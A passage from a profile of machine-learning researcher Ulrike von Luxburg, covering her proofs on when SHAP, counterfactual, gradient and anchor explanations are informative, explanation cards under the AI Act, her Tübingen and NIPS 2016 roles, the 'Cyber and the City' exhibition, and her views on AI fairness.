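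The refused loan shows how a counterfactual can be informative. Suppose the applicant's score is −1 at €30,000 and would be 0, just enough for approval, at €40,000. She also knows that the score changes by at most 0.2 for every €1,000 of income. From her current score alone, she can conclude that her score at €50,000 would be within 20 × 0.2 = 4 of −1, so it lies in [−5, 3]. The counterfactual is only €10,000 away from €50,000, so the score must also be within 2 of 0, which narrows the range to [−2, 2]. Without the limit on change, she could conclude nothing about her score at €50,000 from either known score.

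This example gives the intuition, while the proof compares the complexity of whole sets of functions. The limit on change is the Lipschitz condition from von Luxburg's first prize-winning paper. The example also shows that "informative" is a weak standard, since the applicant still can't tell whether she would get the loan at €50,000.

The team proved results for four kinds of explanation: SHAP, counterfactuals, gradients and anchors. Gradients describe how fast the score changes with each feature at the applicant's own data point. An anchor is a rule such as "the bank refuses applicants under 30 without savings", together with the share of cases in which it holds.

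| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with tiny wiggles | linear functions; functions with bounded, slowly changing gradients; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of unlimited depth; sums of such trees, one per feature | decision trees of limited depth |
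| Anchor with exceptions | decision trees of unlimited depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | decision trees of unlimited depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | decision trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the provider also discloses the score at the counterfactual |

Anchors without exceptions are informative even for trees of unlimited depth, and so are counterfactuals guaranteed to be the nearest ones. With such a counterfactual, any application closer to the applicant's own than the counterfactual is would have the same outcome as the applicant's. Practical algorithms search for a close alternative but do not guarantee that it is the nearest.

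The SHAP result is the most surprising, because SHAP depends on how the model behaves across much of the population. It holds because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for points that share at least one exact feature value with her. A tree of unlimited depth can enclose each noisy point in a box small enough to exclude all such points, so it can fit the noise as well as before and still produce the required SHAP values.

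A developer can also make an explanation informative by adding to it, without simplifying the model. For functions with bounded gradients, a gradient alone is not informative, but it becomes so if the developer guarantees that gradients change only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant.

Real decision trees always have limited depth, so formally they belong in the table's right-hand column. This may matter little in practice, because the proof for counterfactuals on trees of depth K requires a sample of at least 2^K − 1 points, or about a billion at depth 30. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that the next step is to measure how much information an explanation contains. Still, they find it hard to imagine that today's local post-hoc explanations could satisfy the AI Act unless providers add guarantees of this kind.

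### Replies from defenders

One can object that an explanation only has to account for one decision and need not reveal anything about the rest of the function. The team replies that they are judging algorithms, not single explanations, and that all the common algorithms also probe the function at other points. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if the bank would really have approved the loan at €40,000, that fact is worth knowing whatever the function does elsewhere. But few applicants will come back with exactly €40,000 and everything else unchanged.

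A more technical reply to the charge that providers can choose among methods arbitrarily is that regulators could limit the choice. According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error they use. A regulator could therefore prescribe both for a given purpose, although the bank would still choose the model.

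*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a different test: whether an explanation improves somebody's decisions. The two tests can give different results. A display that highlights a patient's highest reading without consulting the model is uninformative by the earlier test, yet it might help a busy doctor. Such a display would not help an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model did. The Lamarr Institute's *Explanation good, all good?* makes the more modest claim that explainable AI can help to inform consumers when combined with other measures. That is easy to accept, although the other measures may account for most of the benefit.

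Other researchers have found further problems. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs models that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a model's output can change, but whose SHAP scores still rank the features misleadingly. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, found that LIME and local Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, cannot reliably detect locally important features even with exact computation and independent features. Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, proved that certain explanations with guarantees can be computed efficiently for a model as a whole but are NP-hard to compute for single decisions.

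Even the exception for science is disputed. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) points out that even if a model predicts a phenomenon well and an explanation describes the model correctly, the model may work differently from the phenomenon. Such explanations can suggest hypotheses, but scientists need other evidence to confirm them.

### Explanation cards and the AI Act

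Von Luxburg's group has since proposed a remedy. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) want providers to attach a card to each explanation stating how far it holds. Their example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The bank advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. On the card, the bank adds that this advice remains valid for any higher amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but that a new job, for example, could change the outcome. The researchers prove that a counterfactual with such a region of stability is informative. The region may be too small to be useful, but the applicant can then see this from the card.

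They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. In one example, a patient's predicted risk falls with age even though the SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients. This happens because the SHAP values of other features can also change with age. The card shows how much the prediction changes when age varies, for the patient and the 50 most similar cases. If these changes vary widely, the doctor should not read the SHAP plot as a description of how the model treats age.

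The cards shift the work of interpretation from the recipient to the provider, but the conflict of interest remains because the bank also writes the card. An applicant who follows the advice and is refused again could at least point to a specific false statement, but the bank may have retrained its model in the meantime. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, another 2025 paper that von Luxburg co-wrote, deals with this problem. If many applicants follow the same advice, they change the data, and the retrained model may still reject them.

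The final AI Act went further than the draft that von Luxburg and her co-authors criticised in 2022. Article 86 gives people a right, under certain conditions, to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions based on high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. This right was originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Günther and colleagues give these dates for Articles 8 to 15, which contain the requirements. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and it is unclear from these dates whether it has also been postponed. Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help providers meet Article 13, under which a bank or hospital must be able to interpret the output of a system it uses.

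The DFG is funding von Luxburg's work on the remaining mathematical questions from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2028. According to the University of Tübingen's *Theoretical guarantees for explainable machine learning*, the project aims to prove guarantees for methods such as SHAP that assign a contribution to each feature, and to identify the assumptions these guarantees need. It is also intended for scientists in other fields, who use explanations to "confirm" that their models are trustworthy.

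## Roles in Tübingen, in the research community and in public debate

Since 2019 von Luxburg has been a spokesperson of the Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", a research consortium led from the University of Tübingen. It is the largest project she runs, and her partners in it are scientists who rely on machine learning, who are also one audience for her current DFG project. Tübingen has several other AI institutions, and many people work in more than one of them.

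### How the Tübingen institutions fit together

Von Luxburg is employed by the university, but she has also worked with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a separate research institution with a site in Tübingen. She led a group there until 2012 and later returned as a Max Planck Fellow. According to idw, the fellowship programme promotes cooperation between university professors and Max Planck researchers. An institute press release on idw describes her as a fellow when the Cluster won its first funding, and Die Junge Akademie still listed her as one in 2023. The institute now lists her among its fellowship alumni, so the post has ended, but none of these sources gives its exact dates.

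The university and the institute jointly run the Tübingen AI Center, which began as a competence centre for machine learning with funding from the federal research ministry. Von Luxburg has sat on its steering committee since 2018, according to the Leopoldina. Her colleague Matthias Bethge was its director in March 2021, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021).

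Cyber Valley is a wider alliance that includes companies, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart. The Max Planck institute announced the alliance's launch on 15 December 2016. The youngest of these institutions is the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which opened in July 2023 and works closely with the Max Planck institute, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH* (2023). Von Luxburg's CVs list no post at Cyber Valley or the ELLIS Institute, but they include her role in another DFG research centre, SFB 1233, where she has worked since 2017 on how the task changes visual processing.

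### The Cluster of Excellence

A Cluster of Excellence is a large consortium that wins its funding in a competition of the German federal and state governments. Its spokespersons lead it and are accountable for it to the DFG. Von Luxburg shares this role with Philipp Berens, a professor of neuroscience who directs the Hertie Institute for AI in Brain Health in Tübingen.

The Cluster's premise is that machine learning can do more for science than make isolated predictions. It might also help researchers to choose hypotheses and design experiments. The DFG's *EXC 2064* entry sets out four areas of work:

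- algorithms that find causal relationships in data, and so help to explain as well as predict
- tools for estimating how uncertain a model's results are
- ways for scientists to understand and control each stage of the process
- the philosophy and ethics of using machine learning in science.

The money pays for research in these areas and for new posts. In October 2026, for example, Felix Rusche became an assistant professor at the Cluster. Besides the two spokespersons, the DFG names 23 participating researchers, from fields as different as physics, linguistics and philosophy. They include Bernhard Schölkopf, von Luxburg's doctoral supervisor, and Matthias Hein, her long-standing co-author.

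Von Luxburg helped to create the conditions for the consortium's work, but the results belong to its many groups and are not her own findings. In the first funding period, its members learned more about the basic building blocks of the brain and about gravitational waves, as the University of Tübingen's *We Made It* (2025) reports. In November 2026 the university's *Latest news from our cluster* counted 53 accepted papers at that year's NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018).

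On 22 May 2025 the DFG announced that the Cluster would receive another seven years of funding from 2026, as one of 70 clusters across Germany. The partners now include the ELLIS Institute, two Max Planck institutes, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences. The new programme starts from the weaknesses of machine learning methods in reliability, robustness and interpretability, which brings it closer to von Luxburg's research. It also has applied goals, such as identifying what causes diseases to progress.

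### The institute for AI and law

Von Luxburg coordinates the CZS Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Law with the law professors Stefan Thomas and Michèle Finck, her co-author on the 2022 paper about legal duties to explain. The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (CZS), a foundation, funds the institute. Its term runs from 2024 to 2031, according to the University of Tübingen's *CZS* project entry. The entry's reason for having an institute is that computer scientists and lawyers know they need each other but do research so differently that joint work is hard to keep going. The institute therefore employs doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from both fields.

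In July 2026 Kristof Meding took up a seat for the institute on the Advisory Forum of the EU's AI Act, which advises the European Commission and the AI Board on putting the law into practice. Finck joined the Act's Scientific Panel as an independent expert at the same time. The University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) announced both appointments. Von Luxburg sits on neither body. The Scientific Panel advises, among other things, on when a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk, a finding that can lead to restrictions on the model or even a ban.

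### Running NIPS in 2016

Her best-documented work for the research community is as programme chair of the 2016 NIPS conference, where she and Isabelle Guyon had final responsibility for choosing the papers. The conference received 2,425 submissions, almost 40% more than the year before, and had 3,242 active reviewers (her CV gives 2,500 and 3,500). The hardest 5% of cases alone would have given the two chairs about as many papers to read as there are in the whole COLT conference.

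They therefore delegated work to 100 area chairs, who each handled 20 to 30 papers and made decisions together in assigned "buddy pairs". To find enough reviewers, they also asked authors to volunteer. The conference accepted 568 papers, or 23% of submissions.

Afterwards the two chairs and three colleagues analysed the data in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017). They found that nearly 60% of scores were 3 out of 5 or higher, although the guidelines reserved such scores for the best 30% of papers. Many authors therefore received a rejection despite good scores. The team suggested showing authors how their paper ranked against the others instead of a raw score.

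The volunteers, most of them doctoral students, scored papers much as the invited reviewers did, with a small difference on clarity. They also seemed to agree with one another about as often as the reviewers did. This second finding is weak because the team had only about 40 cases per criterion in which two volunteers had compared the same two papers, so it could easily have missed moderate differences.

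Authors submitted rebuttals, their written replies to reviewers, for 2,188 papers, but reviewers changed their scores in only 1,193 of the 12,154 reviews received by then, and the average change was less than 0.1 points. Shah and colleagues pointed out that reviewers may have changed their minds without updating their scores. They also proposed trying a formal appeals process focused on borderline papers.

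To measure how much chance was involved, the team looked for the "messy middle", the largest range of papers within which two reviewers agreed on the better of two papers only about half the time. It covered 45% of submissions in 2015 and 30% in 2016. In 2016 this range was the top 30% by average score rather than the middle, so reviewers could tell strong papers from weak ones but hardly agreed on how to rank the strong ones. The improvement on 2015 is uncertain because the chairs had replaced a single score from 1 to 10 with four separate scores.

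Two of the checks used ideas close to von Luxburg's research. In one, the team built a graph that linked any two reviewers who had assessed the same paper, and used a spectral method to look for groups with few links to the rest. Such isolation can bias decisions. The 2015 data contained one such group, mostly from reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error), but the 2016 data contained none.

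For the other check, which took place after the reviewing, 2,189 reviewers ranked all the papers they had read. On any single criterion, they had given equal scores to more than 30% of the pairs of papers they could compare, and a ranking breaks such ties. The rankings also revealed mistakes. In 349 cases, a reviewer had ranked a paper with a supposedly "fatal flaw" above one without. The team recommended collecting both scores and rankings, and contacting reviewers about contradictions before making final decisions.

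Von Luxburg and Guyon, who also put on an "Exhibition of Rejected Papers", were general chairs of the conference in 2017. The University of Tübingen lists these further posts:

| Organisation or journal | Von Luxburg's post | Years |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Executive board member | 2017–2020 |
| International Machine Learning Society, which runs the ICML conference | Board member | 2015–2018 |
| Association for Computational Learning, which runs COLT | Steering committee member | 2017–2019 |
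| COLT | Programme chair, with Sham Kakade | 2011 |
| *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | Action editor | 2008–2018 |
| *Statistics and Computing* | Associate editor | 2007–2010 |

The Leopoldina, whose academy for young scientists she had belonged to until 2013, made her a full member in 2020.

### "Cyber and the City"

In 2018 Tübingen residents learned that Amazon planned a large research centre as part of Cyber Valley. Opponents demonstrated and occupied a university lecture hall for several weeks. The art historian Johannes Grave, a vice president of the DFG, recalled in *Laudatio von Professor Dr. Johannes Grave anlässlich der Verleihung des Communicator-Preises 2024* (2024) that the dispute began with Amazon's plans but soon concerned AI in general.

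Von Luxburg responded by helping to make an exhibition about it with Thomas Thiemeyer, a professor of museum studies, and Tim Schaffarczik, a doctoral researcher in cultural anthropology. Guido Szymanska and Wiebke Ratzeburg worked on it for the City Museum. Von Luxburg credits 36 master's students from anthropology and machine learning, while the university's Ludwig-Uhland-Institut counts 32. According to the institute, 12 students from its own programme curated the show, and 20 machine learning students designed and programmed exhibits under von Luxburg's direction.

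The exhibition, "Cyber and the City: Künstliche Intelligenz bewegt Tübingen" (roughly, "Artificial Intelligence Moves Tübingen"), had stations where visitors could try out how machine learning works. It also covered the local protests and the people on each side, according to Stadt Tübingen's *Cyber and the City* (2024). Critics explained at length what they thought was dangerous about AI and wrong with Cyber Valley. Grave praised the choice of the City Museum over a university building because the researchers were not presenting their view as hosts in their own building.

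It opened to visitors on 11 February 2023 and was originally due to close on 22 October, but ran until 21 January 2024. By early December 2023, about 40,000 people had visited, in a city of around 90,000. Accompanying events included a retro gaming night and a panel discussion on who controls AI.

The DFG and the Stifterverband, an association that supports German science, gave von Luxburg, Schaffarczik and Thiemeyer the 2024 Communicator Award, worth €50,000. The jury chose them from 38 applications and nominations, according to the DFG's *2024 Communicator Award Goes to “Cyber and the City” Research Team* (2024). That year the three also shared the university's prize for science communication equally with the historian Klaus Gestwa, as Uni Tübingen aktuell's *Auszeichnung für innovative Wissenschaftskommunikation* (2024) reports.

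Grave said that even critics of Cyber Valley felt the team had included them properly and thought the project a success. He was speaking at the award ceremony, so his account is a sympathetic one. The attendance figure is high for a museum of this kind, but we can't tell from it whether any visitors changed their minds.

### What she has said about AI

Von Luxburg also explains AI in lectures, many of them free online. Her department gave her a teaching award in 2022 for her course "Statistical Machine Learning". She has given a talk for children on why AI is not always fair.

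Her fullest public statement is from 25 February 2021, when she spoke at a hearing of the German Ethics Council. She praised systems that recognise skin cancer at least as well as the best specialists, and called automatic translation fascinating. But autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the prediction of who will commit a crime turned her stomach, according to the edited transcript, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2021). She thought the most important cases to discuss lay in between, where companies and public bodies use AI to assess loan applications, select job applicants or filter news. She also worried that anyone with a computer science degree can in principle apply machine learning, whereas nuclear technology and biotechnology require a laboratory and specialists.

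In her slides, *Ethik und KI* (2021), she wrote that strong AI, meaning machines with real intelligence, did not worry her and that she saw no intelligence in current systems or on the horizon. She argued that a learning algorithm merely searches a set of functions for one that fits the data, and that people are amazed and call it intelligent when it finds a solution no human would have thought of, such as a brilliant move in the board game Go. She wanted the council to concentrate on problems that already existed.

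The argument is debatable, because a search could in principle find a function that behaves intelligently. She also made it almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it would be wrong to present it as her view of today's systems or as a general verdict on catastrophic risk.

Her points about bias are less dated. A system trained on newspaper texts completed "man is to surgeon as woman is to..." with "nurse". She had read of a job centre that was considering software to sort unemployed people by how easy they would be to place. Since women had often worked part-time and migrants had often held low-skilled jobs, such software would repeat those patterns. She said that AI is never neutral and that developers can sometimes correct a bias in part, but that no technical method prevents it automatically.

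She told the council that there are many sensible definitions of fairness and that they provably exclude one another. In an undated interview with Machine Learning for Science, the Cluster's blog, she used university admissions to explain two of them. Demographic parity would give half of the places to women and half to men. Equalised odds would give equally able applicants the same chance, whatever their sex.

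Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are able to complete the course. Let a be the chance of admission for an able applicant and b the chance for anyone else. Under equalised odds, the university admits on average 60a + 40b men and 40a + 60b women. These numbers are equal only if a = b, which means ability plays no part in the decision. A university that wants to select by ability therefore cannot satisfy both definitions.

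Von Luxburg also said at the hearing that fairness always reduces accuracy. With 100 places, a perfect selection in this example would admit the 60 able men and 40 able women. To admit 50 of each, the university must reject at least 10 able men and accept 10 women who are not able to complete the course. In the interview she asked society, "How much is fairness worth to us?" Her "always" needs a qualification, because if the records used to judge ability are themselves unfair to women, some of the apparent loss of accuracy is not real.

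She would not hand some decisions over to an algorithm at all, such as whether somebody goes to prison or whether the authorities take a child away from its parents. She doesn't accept the usual reply that the software would only make suggestions, because a judge who is short of time will tend to follow them. In medicine, she expects that well-made systems for suggesting diagnoses or drugs will do more good than harm. She also concedes that machines could sometimes be fairer than people, who have biases of their own.

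At the hearing she called urgently for regulation and more transparency, and warned that explanations could at best support users, since providers can manipulate them. In the interview she wondered how a public authority could certify an algorithm as fair without revealing the company's secrets, and said she and her colleagues had no solution yet. Testing by outside examiners, which she suggested in her 2022 paper with Finck, could be part of a solution, but someone would still have to decide which definition of fairness the model must meet.
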